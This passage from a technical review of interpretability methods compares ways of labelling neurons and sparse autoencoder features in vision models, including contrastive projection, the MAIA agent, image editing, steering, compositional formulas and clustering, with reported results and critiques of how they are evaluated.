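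They tested this on 200 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations, which gave 600 candidate labels. With both grids, an average of 529 of the 600 labels were distinct, compared with 390 when the model saw only the top-activating images. The average label length also rose from 10.7 to 13.1 characters.

More variety probably means the model gave fewer features the same generic label, although random mistakes would also be varied. The labels' CLIP similarity to the top-activating images rose by only 1.0%, and their similarity to the contrastive images fell by only 0.6%. The correlation score improved for all but one of the vision-language models tested, with the largest gain, over 18%, for a model with 38 billion parameters. The correlation score is better evidence because it uses a broad set of images, not just the ones in the two grids.

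In one of their examples, a feature's top images showed women in varied settings, while the second grid, of similar images with weak activations, showed mostly men. From the top images alone, the model proposed labels about human activity. With both grids, its labels were consistently about women.

The prompt still has some of FALCON's fragility because it requires concepts to be absent from the second grid. A vision-language model can presumably ignore one stray piece of cardboard there, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to do so.

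### Subtracting what two images have in common

Contrastive Semantic Projection, or CSP, is Bouanani and colleagues' method for choosing among the candidates. It extends SemanticLens, and replaces FALCON's deletion of words with a subtraction of vectors. In the main experiment it starts with a unit's 30 top-activating images. For each of these, *x⁺*, it looks through the probing set for the most similar image that activates the unit less than average:

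$$x^- = \arg\max_{x:\ a(x) < \mu} \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x) \rangle$$

Here *a(x)* is the unit's activation on image *x*, μ is its mean activation, and *φ(x)* is CLIP's vector for the image, scaled to length 1. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is larger when two vectors point in more similar directions.

CSP then subtracts some of what the two images share:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\, \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle\, \phi(x^-)$$

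The number γ sets how much CSP subtracts. If γ is 0, the first vector doesn't change, and if it is 1, CSP removes everything in that vector that lies along the direction of the second.

Finally, it adds up the 30 adjusted vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activations. It then takes the inner product of this sum with CLIP's vector for each candidate label and chooses the label with the highest result.

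A simplified version of the carton example shows why this can work. Suppose CLIP had one direction for cartons and another, at right angles to it, for cats. A photo of a cat in a carton might have the vector (0.6, 0.8), where the first number stands for the carton and the second for the cat. Without any subtraction, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" scores 0.6, so the label is wrong. The most similar photo with a weak activation might be a cat on a sofa, with the vector (0, 1). The inner product of the two photos is 0.8, so the adjusted vector is (0.6, 0) when γ is 1 and (0.6, 0.4) when γ is 0.5. "Carton" scores higher than "cat" in both cases.

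Bouanani and colleagues compared CSP with three other methods on 200 units from each of four sources (two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders). Their generated-image score is the unit's average activation on pictures generated from the label, as a percentage of its highest activation in the probing set. The table gives this score for the two sources where CSP gained most, and the correlation score averaged over all four. Every method chose labels from the same list of class names, with no candidates added by a vision-language model.

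| Method | Generated images, ResNet-50 | Generated images, sparse autoencoder | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.2% | 50.4% | 0.233 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 53.2% | 0.237 |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0% | 53.7% | 0.276 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 34.4% | 57.2% | 0.242 |

CSP also had the highest generated-image score of the four methods on the other two sources, but only by about one percentage point. On correlation, it came second to Linear Explanations, which fits labels to the whole range of a unit's activations.

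The subtraction itself seems to account for the improvement over SemanticLens. When Bouanani and colleagues set γ to 0, the ResNet-50 score fell to 28.2%, the same as SemanticLens, and it rose steadily as they increased γ. Cruder uses of the same contrastive images helped little. Subtracting the average vector of the contrastive images from that of the top-activating ones gave 28.4%. Subtracting the label scores, which Bouanani and colleagues regard as a softer version of FALCON, gave 29.6%.

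Adding candidates from the two-grid prompt raised CSP's score on the ResNet-50 to 41.2%. Candidates from top-activating images alone had already raised it to 39.1%, so most of the gain came from better candidate phrases and didn't require contrastive images.

The scores don't show how many of the corrected labels had named a co-occurring feature, because a label's score on generated images can also improve when the label becomes more specific. The units were the 200 from each source with the highest average activation, and labels for less active units might not improve as much.

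### When the subtraction removes too much

One sparse autoencoder feature responds to elephants, and the other methods labelled it correctly. With γ at 1, CSP changed the label to "elephant tree", a kind of plant. The contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat, so the subtraction removed most of what elephants have in common with other animals and left something closer to a plant with "elephant" in its name. With γ at 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

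This failure follows from how CSP selects contrastive images. The method relies on these images containing the incidental things and lacking the thing that activates the unit. Images of other animals lack the elephant, but those animals share many traits with it that belong in the label. Bouanani and colleagues describe a related problem for units that need two things at once. If a unit responds only to cats in cartons, and the contrastive images all show cats elsewhere, CSP may remove "cat" and return "carton".

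CSP did worse on the skin images. Bouanani and colleagues tested 64 features, with 16 pairs of images for each. They used only the correlation score because they had no suitable model to generate skin images. With a basic list of candidates that included eight diagnoses, full-strength CSP scored 0.122, compared with 0.183 for SemanticLens and 0.215 for CLIP-Dissect. Weaker subtraction scored higher, but none of the strengths they tried beat SemanticLens.

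This is probably because CLIP produces similar embeddings for all close-up photos of skin. The average similarity between the top-activating and contrastive sets was 0.96. Fully subtracting one vector from another with that similarity leaves a vector only 0.28 times as long as the original, so small irrelevant differences between the photos can easily affect the label. Subtracting at half strength leaves a vector 0.56 times as long.

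With new candidates from a vision-language model that saw both sets of images, half-strength CSP scored 0.253, the best result in the skin experiment, compared with 0.229 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.216 for full-strength CSP. So the method can work on such images, but the best strength varies, since full or nearly full subtraction worked best on the photos of everyday things. There is no principled way yet to choose γ in advance.

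### Editing the image

A small or specialised collection may also have no contrastive image, meaning one that closely resembles a top-activating photo but doesn't activate the unit. Researchers can instead change a single thing in an image and measure the unit's activation again. If they replace the cat in the carton with a loaf of bread and the activation stays the same, the cat isn't needed to activate the unit.

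MAIA, the agent that experiments on units, can do this using separate models that generate and edit images. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe an experiment in which MAIA tests a neuron on a bow tie worn by a pet and one worn by a child. They built MAIA from GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023. They tried to limit confirmation bias by letting MAIA prompt a new instance of GPT-4V, with no knowledge of earlier experiments, to describe images.

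Their best test of whether MAIA can recognise a co-occurring feature used Spawrious, a collection of generated images of four dog breeds. Each breed usually appears with a particular background in the training images, such as snow or a beach, but the pairings change in the test images. A classifier that has learned the backgrounds instead of the dogs therefore does badly on the test.

Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these images and picked the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in its final layer. MAIA examined each one to determine whether it responded to a single breed regardless of the background, often by generating images of all four breeds in different settings. MAIA kept 22 neurons, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on those alone.

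| Neurons used | Number | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All, original model | 512 | 73.1% |
| Most informative | 50 | 77.9% |
| Most informative | 22 | 75.7% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |

Using fewer neurons can't explain the improvement, since 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method did much worse. That method reached 86.5% when it could use images in which breeds and backgrounds were balanced, but MAIA had no such images. The improvement is strong evidence that experiments of this kind can separate a dog from its background. The task was easier than labelling, though, because the instructions named the four breeds and five backgrounds, and MAIA only had to answer yes or no.

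For open-ended labels, the results are good but less directly relevant. Rott Shaham and colleagues used the labels to predict which generated images would activate a neuron. On a ResNet-152, images that matched MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 3.50, compared with 2.99 for MILAN's labels and 4.15 for those of human experts who used the same tools. The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour, some of which responded to one thing only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons. The experts labelled only a quarter of the artificial neurons, and on those the judges preferred MAIA's label to theirs in 53% of comparisons. Both figures combine different kinds of neuron, so they don't show how well MAIA did on the ones that depend on context.

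### MAIA's mistakes

MAIA's editing model had trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and with instructions that depended on where things were in the image. The image generator sometimes gave a colour or other property to the wrong object. Rott Shaham and colleagues told MAIA to ask for "a plain shirt" in place of a bow tie, because the editing model handled replacements better than removals, but some edits still failed. These failures sometimes led MAIA to the wrong label. A failed edit is especially misleading in a test for co-occurring features, because if an edit meant to remove a cat leaves it in the picture, an unchanged activation doesn't show whether the unit depends on the cat.

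MAIA can also stop too early. In one case, it generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more than any of the real photos had, then based an overly specific label on that image without testing anything else. This is the same error as naming the cat, although here MAIA had added the water itself.

Some of the published instructions may encourage this error. In the dog experiment, MAIA was instructed to update its hypothesis only if activations were higher than in previous experiments. That is a poor rule for finding a co-occurring feature, because the most informative result is often a low activation, such as when an image of a cat without a carton leaves the unit inactive.

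Better models have solved some of these problems, but not all. Replacing the original image generator with the newer DALL-E 3 raised the average activation from 3.56 to 4.64 on a sample of ResNet-152 neurons. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that when MAIA was rerun with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4V, it failed on the first attempt to describe about 10 neurons from a ResNet-50 and 20 from a vision transformer. The open models tested in that paper couldn't run MAIA well and often failed to write working code. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* included a shortened version of MAIA for models that run on a user's own machines. It makes one to three edits or new images at a time and must conclude after 25 rounds.

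In that version, the agent stops when it is confident, which would not have prevented the underwater mistake. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a more promising approach. Its agent, SAIA, runs experiments much like MAIA's to find the visual attributes that a model relies on. After reaching a conclusion, SAIA generates new images to test it, measures the model's scores on them, and decides whether to experiment further. A few new images on dry land might have been enough to catch the underwater mistake.

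### Removing the labelled object from a photograph

A simpler use of editing is to check a finished label. Zaigrajew and colleagues checked some of LINE's labels for ResNet-50 neurons this way. They took photos that strongly activated a neuron, told an editing model to remove the labelled object and leave everything else unchanged, and measured the activation again. When the model removed a volcano from photos for one neuron and a steam train from photos for another, both activations fell almost to zero. Removing or altering a barometer reduced the activation of a third neuron.

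The results make it unlikely that these labels name something that merely appears alongside the feature. If the unit had been responding to, say, a particular kind of sky in the same photos, removing the volcano should have made little difference.

They don't show that the labels are otherwise correct. Removing a steam train also removes a train, some wheels and probably a cloud of steam, so the activation would fall just as far if the neuron responded to any of those. The test could rule out "cat" for the carton unit, because removing the cat would leave the activation high, but it couldn't distinguish "carton" from "cardboard".

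Zaigrajew and colleagues also report failures. For two neurons, the editing model left the object in some of the photos. For another, it changed unrelated things, and the activation went up in one photo out of six. The edited images sometimes had a different resolution from the originals, which the researchers noticed more when they edited many images. The difference in resolution could reduce activations by itself, a serious problem because the test counts a fall in activation as success. They conclude that a person still has to inspect the edits, and they don't report how many labels passed overall.

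A control would make the test much more convincing. The editor could remove another object of similar size from each photo, or resave the photo at the new resolution with nothing removed. If the activation fell only when the editor removed the labelled object, damage to the image would be an unlikely explanation for the drop.

### Steering a feature and asking what the model sees

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the problem of misleading photos because it doesn't use photos. The method applies to models in which an image network passes its output to a language model. The researchers feed the image network a plain white picture and, at a chosen layer, add the vector of one sparse autoencoder feature, multiplied by a fixed strength, at every position in the image. They then ask the language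 model to describe the highlighted element and use its answer as the label.

A label made by steering a feature on a blank picture can't include a cat or spider just because one was in the same photo as the feature. For one feature, a language model that saw the top-activating images wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with dark berries.

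Ferrando and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. For each of two models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, they took the 300 features on which the labels from steering and from top-activating images differed most in how well they matched the active regions of real photos. They then counted the features for which steering gave a background label, such as foliage, and the other method gave an animal. When the language model saw whole photos with the active regions highlighted, this happened for 125 features on InternVL3, or 41.7%. (For Gemma 3 they give the same count but a percentage of 47.7%, so one of those two numbers must be a misprint.)

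The figure can't be generalized to all features, because Ferrando and colleagues chose the features on which the methods disagreed most. Steering scores zero on this measure by definition, since its labels determine which features count as background.

In a less prominent part of the same comparison, Ferrando and colleagues hid everything outside the active regions instead of highlighting them. The number of animal labels fell from 125 to 19 on InternVL3, and to 23 on Gemma 3. This method may be more useful than steering because it is much simpler and seems to prevent most of these errors. Like SAND's masks, however, it also hides any context that a unit depends on.

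Steering alone usually gives worse labels by other measures. The table shows the probability that an image made from the label activated the feature more than a random photo did, where 0.5 is chance. The combined method steers the feature while also showing the language model the top-activating images.

| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, blank picture | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images, rest hidden | 0.723 | 0.768 |
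| Top images, regions highlighted | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Combined, rest hidden | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Combined, regions highlighted | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The combined method clearly performs best here, but it does little to prevent labels that name co-occurring features. Even with highlighted regions, it gave animal labels to 117 of the 300 InternVL3 features, only 8 fewer than using top-activating images alone. Its higher scores must therefore come mostly from something other than avoiding this error.

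Steering may score low partly because it shows what a feature makes the language model describe, whereas the test measures what activates the feature. The two are often related but can differ. Steering also adds the feature at full strength to every part of a blank picture, which doesn't happen with ordinary photos.

The language model may also make things up. When Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 3 the blank picture without steering any feature, the two smaller versions correctly described a white space, but the largest, which they used for their main results, described a stylised bird in flight. When they replaced real features with random vectors, the labels scored 0.439, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.691 for real features in the same test. So the labels do depend on the feature, but some details in them might not.

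Ferrando and colleagues used steering to check labels from top-activating images, keeping only the features for which the two methods gave labels similar in meaning. The more similar they required the labels to be, the better the remaining labels from top-activating images did on generated images. Steering needs no collection of photos and only one short answer from the language model for each feature, so it is an efficient way to find labels that deserve a closer look. It can't be used on an ordinary ResNet-50 neuron, because that network has no language model attached to produce a description.

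## One label for a unit with several meanings

A label can be wrong because it leaves out some of what activates the unit. A well-known example is a neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier from 2014, which responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) gives it as an example of a polysemantic neuron, because cats and cars seem unrelated. The label "cat face" would correctly describe some of the images that activate the neuron, but it would omit the fronts of cars.

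In October 2026, Cammarata disputed this example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence from Inception v1, including that for this neuron.

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) studied neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. They recorded activations on 23,000 pictures with text and looked at the 50 examples that activated each neuron most. One neuron responded strongly to both donuts and carrots. Another responded to people in some pictures and to a bracket in others.

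It isn't always clear whether a unit has two meanings or one. Xu and colleagues point out that "airplane" and "airport" could count as separate concepts or as parts of "aviation". A reasonable test is whether the unit also responds to other things that the shared word covers. If the LLaVA neuron that responds to donuts and carrots also responded to bread and soup, it would have one broad meaning, and "food" would be the right label. Xu and colleagues don't report how it responds to other foods, so it is likely but not proven to have two meanings.

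### What a one-concept label leaves out

Treating a polysemantic unit as "A or B" makes it easy to calculate what a one-concept label misses. In an invented example, donuts appear in 100 of a probing set's 10,000 images and carrots in another 100. The unit responds strongly to those 200 images and no others. Food of some kind appears in 2,000 images, including all 200.

| Label | Images with the concept | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
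|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| donut | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| carrot | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| food | 2,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| donut or carrot | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A label that names one of two equally common meanings has full precision but a recall of only one half, or one third if there are three such meanings. A vague label such as "food" has full recall but lower precision, because it covers both meanings and also 1,800 images that don't activate the unit.

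A less common meaning is easier to miss. If 180 of the activating images showed donuts and 20 showed carrots, the label "donut" would have a recall of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.95, and would look excellent. The carrots might not even appear in the evidence. If the unit responds equally strongly to both, there is about a 1 in 5 chance that none of the top 15 images would show a carrot. The chance is higher if it responds a little more strongly to donuts.

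### Why methods choose one meaning or a vague word

A matching method can make either error, depending on the mix of images. SemanticLens, for example, compares each label with the average of the top images' CLIP vectors. Suppose CLIP's vector for donuts were (1, 0), its vector for carrots (0, 1), and its vector for food (0.71, 0.71). If half of the top images showed donuts and half carrots, the average would be (0.5, 0.5). "Food" would score 0.71 and the two correct words only 0.5 each. If 80% of the images showed donuts, the average would be (0.8, 0.2), and "donut" would win with 0.8. The same unit's label would change from "food" to "donut" once donuts made up more than about 71% of the images.

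The instructions used in captioning methods are often part of the problem. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to summarise in one sentence what each neuron detects, and not to list examples of words. One sentence could include both "donuts and carrots", but a model that follows these instructions will probably name a common theme instead. Describe-and-Dissect's label "patterned items" may have a similar cause.

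Bai and colleagues tried a simple change to Describe-and-Dissect that gives a neuron several labels. The modified method keeps several of the top candidate phrases instead of only the best one, then drops any that are too similar to a better one (a CLIP similarity above 0.81). For one neuron in layer 2 of a ResNet-50, the labels covered both polka dots and metal textures, and described the textures as mainly black and white.

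This is better than one label, but the extra labels don't always name alternatives. "Black and white" describes the same images as "polka dots" does, so a reader can't tell whether the neuron needs both features or responds to either. The candidates also still come from a summary of all the captions, and the prompt is written to find what most of them share, so a meaning that appears in only two of ten captions may never become a candidate.

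### Searching for formulas

Compositional Explanations, which Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020, extends Network Dissection from single concepts to formulas that join concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT. With OR, one label can explicitly list a unit's alternative meanings. "Cat OR dog" covers every region that shows either animal, while "cat AND white" covers only the white parts of cats.

Broden's nearly 1,200 concepts give about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, which is too many to score them all. The usual shortcut is *beam search*. It scores every concept by itself and keeps the best few, typically five. It then extends each of these with every other concept and every connective, scores the results, and again keeps the best five. The search stops at a fixed length, usually three concepts, and the formula with the highest overlap becomes the label. This requires scoring only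 about 54,000 formulas per unit.

Beam search can miss the best formula because it drops concepts that score poorly alone and never returns to them, even if they would have fitted the unit very well combined with others.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often this happens by building the first algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula. They start by rewriting the overlap score as

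$$\text{IoU}(L) = \frac{I(L)}{|N| + E(L)}$$

where *N* is the set of positions in all the images where the unit is active, *I(L)* is the number of those positions that the formula *L* covers, and *E(L)* is the number of inactive positions that it covers. They then count positions that belong to just one concept separately from positions that belong to several. For positions with one concept, the effect of OR or AND is easy to calculate exactly. For the rest, the algorithm calculates the lowest and highest possible values.

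With these limits, the algorithm can estimate the highest score that any extension of an unfinished formula could reach. If another formula is certain to score higher than that, the algorithm drops the unfinished one. On Broden, it calculated the exact score of only 47 formulas per unit, on average. It took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as a plain beam search, but improved versions of beam search take about two minutes.

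The table shows how often beam search returned a different formula from the optimal one on Broden. The overlap scores are averages over the units where the two formulas differed.

| Network | Suboptimal formulas | Overlap, beam search | Overlap, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

These percentages are for a collection in which concepts often overlap. The same pixel might count as white, part of a table and part of a kitchen. If concepts never overlapped, AND would always give an empty region and AND NOT would remove nothing, so beam search would have far fewer ways to make an error.

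In most of the suboptimal cases, the two formulas contained different concepts, so the choice between them can matter a lot to a reader. But the gain in overlap is tiny. For DenseNet-161, even the best possible formulas average 0.041, barely above Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. Better searching therefore barely improves how well these labels fit. It mainly shows that formulas with quite different meanings can score nearly the same.

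In one case, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an overlap of 0.036, while the optimal formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. A steel sink should activate the unit only if the optimal formula is right. The difference of 0.004 is weak evidence for either formula, and testing the unit on a few pictures of steel sinks would be a better way to decide.

Longer formulas also get higher scores without necessarily being more informative. Suppose that adding another concept with OR covers Δ*I* more active positions and Δ*E* more inactive ones. From the equation above, the score rises whenever

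$$\frac{\Delta I}{\Delta E} > \text{IoU}(L)$$

At an overlap of 0.073, adding a new concept to the formula can raise the score even if the unit is inactive at 93% of the positions the concept adds. The concept would still have some connection to the unit, since the unit is active at only 0.5% of positions overall. But this could easily be because the concept often appears next to something that activates the unit. A formula with three parts is therefore not good evidence that a unit has three meanings.

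La Rosa and Gilpin note that the maximum score would approach 1 if formulas could be any length. Such a formula would be little more than a list of the places where the unit is active. The limit of three concepts prevents this, but it exists to keep formulas readable and doesn't depend on how many meanings the unit has.

Some formulas also include conditions that can't be tested on the available images. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that ball pits in dining rooms don't activate it, but the collection contains no images of that combination. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score. Their version avoids the untested exception, but it implies that a ball pit in a dining room would activate the unit, which no image supports either.

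### Grouping the images before labelling them

Another approach is to sort the activating images into groups and write a label for each group. This needs no hand-drawn regions or fixed list of concepts, so it suits captioning methods.

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) applies the grouping step to image models. The 100 images that most activated one neuron, number 35, included apples, sports and three pictures dominated by a net-like pattern. The researchers grouped the images with k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of clusters so that each item is close to the centre of its cluster. They measured closeness by the network's activations. The images for neuron 35 formed separate clusters, while those for neuron 16, which seemed to have a single meaning, formed one.

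*PURE* (2024) gives some idea of how common such neurons are. It used k-means on CLIP vectors to split the 100 top-activating images of each of 2,048 neurons into two clusters. For most neurons, the images within a cluster were more alike than the whole set, but k-means tends to have that effect on any varied set of images. The increase in similarity was larger for a few hundred neurons, which suggests that they had at least two distinct meanings.

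The method failed on neuron 1177, which seemed to have three meanings, because two clusters weren't enough to separate them. It is also likely to split a single meaning in two. K-means returns two clusters even for a unit that responds only to dogs, and CLIP might well sort the photos into dogs on snow and dogs on sofas. A captioning model could then write two labels that make the unit look polysemantic when only the background differs. Grouping by the network's own activations, as in the 2023 work, may reduce this risk, but the network also represents backgrounds.

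*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) develops the whole procedure in detail, but for language models. PRISM collects 1,000 pieces of text from the top 1% of a unit's activations, spread evenly across that range so that the strongest don't dominate. It turns each text into a vector, sorts the vectors into five clusters with k-means, and gives the 20 most activating texts from each cluster to a language model, which writes one label per cluster. If the five labels are very similar, the unit probably has only one meaning, so researchers don't need to know the right number of clusters in advance.

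To score a label, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it, then compared the unit's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a text written for the label activates the unit more than a random one does, so 0.5 is chance. The table compares PRISM with earlier methods that give each unit a single label.

| Units | Single label | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
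|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, Gemma | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best of PRISM's five scores, but comparing it with a single label's score is unfair, because the best of five attempts will usually beat one attempt. If the five scores for each GPT-2 XL neuron were random numbers between 0.3 and 1, they would average 0.65, and the best of the five would average 0.88. PRISM's average scores are the fairer comparison. They are about the same as the single-label methods' scores for neurons and lower for sparse autoencoder features.

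The labels contain real information, since the scores fell to about chance when Kopf and colleagues shuffled the texts between clusters or the labels between units. But if a unit had five meanings and PRISM had found them all, each of the five labels should score well, and the averages suggest that many don't.

The test also measures the wrong thing for this purpose. The label "donut" would do very well in it, because texts about donuts would all activate the unit. A second label is useful because it covers activating examples that the first one misses, so its benefit should appear in recall. A better test would join all of a unit's labels with "or" and measure the recall and precision of the combined label. Each extra label would then have to cover new activating examples without adding many inactive ones.

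*NeuronScope* (2026), another method for language models, breaks the evidence into smaller pieces of meaning before clustering it, then uses the unit's activations to revise the labels. A similar method could work on image models, with crops instead of pieces of text. It would help with photos that contain both a donut and a carrot, which k-means has to assign to one cluster or the other.

### Using sparse autoencoder features instead

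If neurons mix unrelated concepts, it might be better to label something else. Anthropic argued this in 2023, on the grounds that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. The most popular replacement is sparse autoencoder features. Two studies from 2026 tested how far these features have one meaning each in vision, and the results are fairly discouraging.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features with labels people had given to images. They used CUB, a collection of bird photos with 312 annotated attributes such as breast pattern, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, with between 128 and 4,096 features each, on the outputs of the image models CLIP and DINOv2.

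For each annotated concept, they looked for the feature whose active images best matched the images with that concept. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

A feature that responded equally often to donuts and carrots would score 0.67 for "donut", and a feature that responded only to donuts would score 1.

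The procedure also allows up to three features to represent one concept together. It picks the feature that best fits the concept, sets aside the images that feature covers, picks another for the remaining images, and stops when the combined score no longer improves. The concept counts as present if any of the chosen features is active. For every type of autoencoder, these groups matched the annotations better than single features did.

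Instead of a neuron with several meanings, a sparse autoencoder may produce several features that each cover part of one concept, and a label such as "donut" would be too broad for any of them. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which might be split into a feature for stripes and one for bellies. Their procedure wouldn't solve that case, because it joins features with "or", and "stripes or belly" also covers striped wings and plain bellies. The procedure is better suited to a concept that the autoencoder has divided into kinds, such as broad and narrow stripes.

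Even the groups of features did much worse than a simple classifier that Klotz and colleagues trained for each concept on the model's full output. The features therefore recovered only part of the information in the model. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since the classifier learned from the annotations and the autoencoders did not. A feature might also have a clear meaning that nobody annotated.

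A match with the annotations could still come from something that merely appears alongside the concept, so Klotz and colleagues also tested the features on edited images. They made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose plain breast becomes spotted, or a street scene with the umbrella removed. The features matched to "spotted breast" should switch on after the edit, and those matched to "solid breast" should switch off. The score is

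$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where Δ<sub>add</sub> is the average change for features matched to the added attribute and Δ<sub>rem</sub> the average change for those matched to the removed one. Each change is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing happens, so a perfect score is 2.

Adding more features did not reliably help. With TopK, a common type of autoencoder, the match with the bird annotations improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Among thousands of features, it is easier to find one that fits the annotations by coincidence, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Their autoencoders were small and trained on specialised collections, so the best size for a general-purpose one could be quite different.

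Klotz and colleagues' most important result may be about an older measure, the monosemanticity score, which researchers have used as evidence that vision features have one meaning each. It measures how similar a feature's strongly activating images are to one another. The score hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones with random weights, or even from random activations. Klotz and colleagues averaged it over whole autoencoders, which it was not designed for, but a good average score is weak evidence that the features are interpretable.

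*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, from September 2026, cites that work but instead tests whether a label can predict a feature's activations. A language model writes a label from captions of small image patches in five top-activating images. It then uses the label and the captions for ten new images, five strongly activating and five random, to predict the activation in each patch. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

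The researchers tested three types of autoencoder on three image models and three collections of photos, which gives nine averages for each type.

| Autoencoder | Share of features active at once | Lowest average score | Highest average score | Mean of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | about 50% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 20% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

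None of these scores is high, but the column for active features makes the lower ones less informative. An autoencoder that uses half of its features for every patch isn't usefully sparse, so training puts little pressure on its features to develop separate meanings. The matching pursuit autoencoders were by far the sparsest and scored best on average. Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the TopK versions were sparser than the vanilla ones and scored much lower.

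The captions also account for some of the low scores. A feature for a particular texture might have one clear meaning and still get a low score if the captions never mention the texture. The researchers acknowledge that errors can build up along the chain of models, and that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a feature is hard to interpret. When they shuffled the captions in one setup, the average score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the method does measure something real.

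They also had 16 people do the same task for two features, one for branches and one for water. The people's scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's. This is encouraging, but it rests on 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The people scored lower than the language model on both features (0.51 against 0.66 for branches, and 0.63 against 0.88 for water), which suggests that the task is hard even when the concept is obvious.

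The label-based scores had no strong correlation with the monosemanticity score or any of the other standard measures in the study. This result and those of Klotz and colleagues make it hard to say how many vision features have only one meaning. Both studies show that someone who labels a feature should check it for several meanings, as with a neuron. Their main experiments compare autoencoders with one another rather than with the neurons they are meant to replace, so they don't show that features are worse than neurons.

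Neurons may also be less mixed than researchers had thought. Cammarata reports that newer network designs, with the same size and training data, make 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in Inception v1. Cammarata calls the essay's overall argument a working hypothesis. In language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic).

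That result is about how neurons affect the output, not what activates them. One of the neurons is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. "John" is a good label for its effect, but a label meant to predict its activations might still need to list both meanings, joined by "or".

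## Labels that describe only the strongest responses

A unit may respond strongly to one thing and moderately to another. A method that uses only the strongest responses will miss the second thing, however many labels it produces for each unit.

Most methods base each label on very few images. MILAN uses 15, and CLIP-Dissect in its usual form uses about 100. If the probing set is the 50,000 photos in the ImageNet validation set, those are 0.03% and 0.2% of the images. Network Dissection uses every image, but it fits each label to only the 0.5% of positions where the unit responds most strongly.

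*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) gives examples of how quickly activations fall after the first few images. For one neuron in the last block of a ResNet-50, the five most activating images have activations between 6.37 and 7.84. The 50th image has an activation of about 4.6, the 500th 2.9 and the 5,000th 1.1. A label based on the top 15 images therefore describes what this neuron does when its activation is above 4.6, but its activation is lower than that on 99.9% of the images.

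### Switching off one channel at a time

Describing only the strongest responses would hardly matter if lower activations had little effect on the network's result. To measure their effect, Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn, ran the ImageNet validation photos through the altered network, and recorded how the result changed for each photo.

They define the impact of channel *k* on image *x* as

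$$I_k(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r(x) - r_{\sim k}(x)}{\sum_{x'} r(x')} - \frac{L(x) - L_{\sim k}(x)}{\sum_{x'} L(x')}\right)$$

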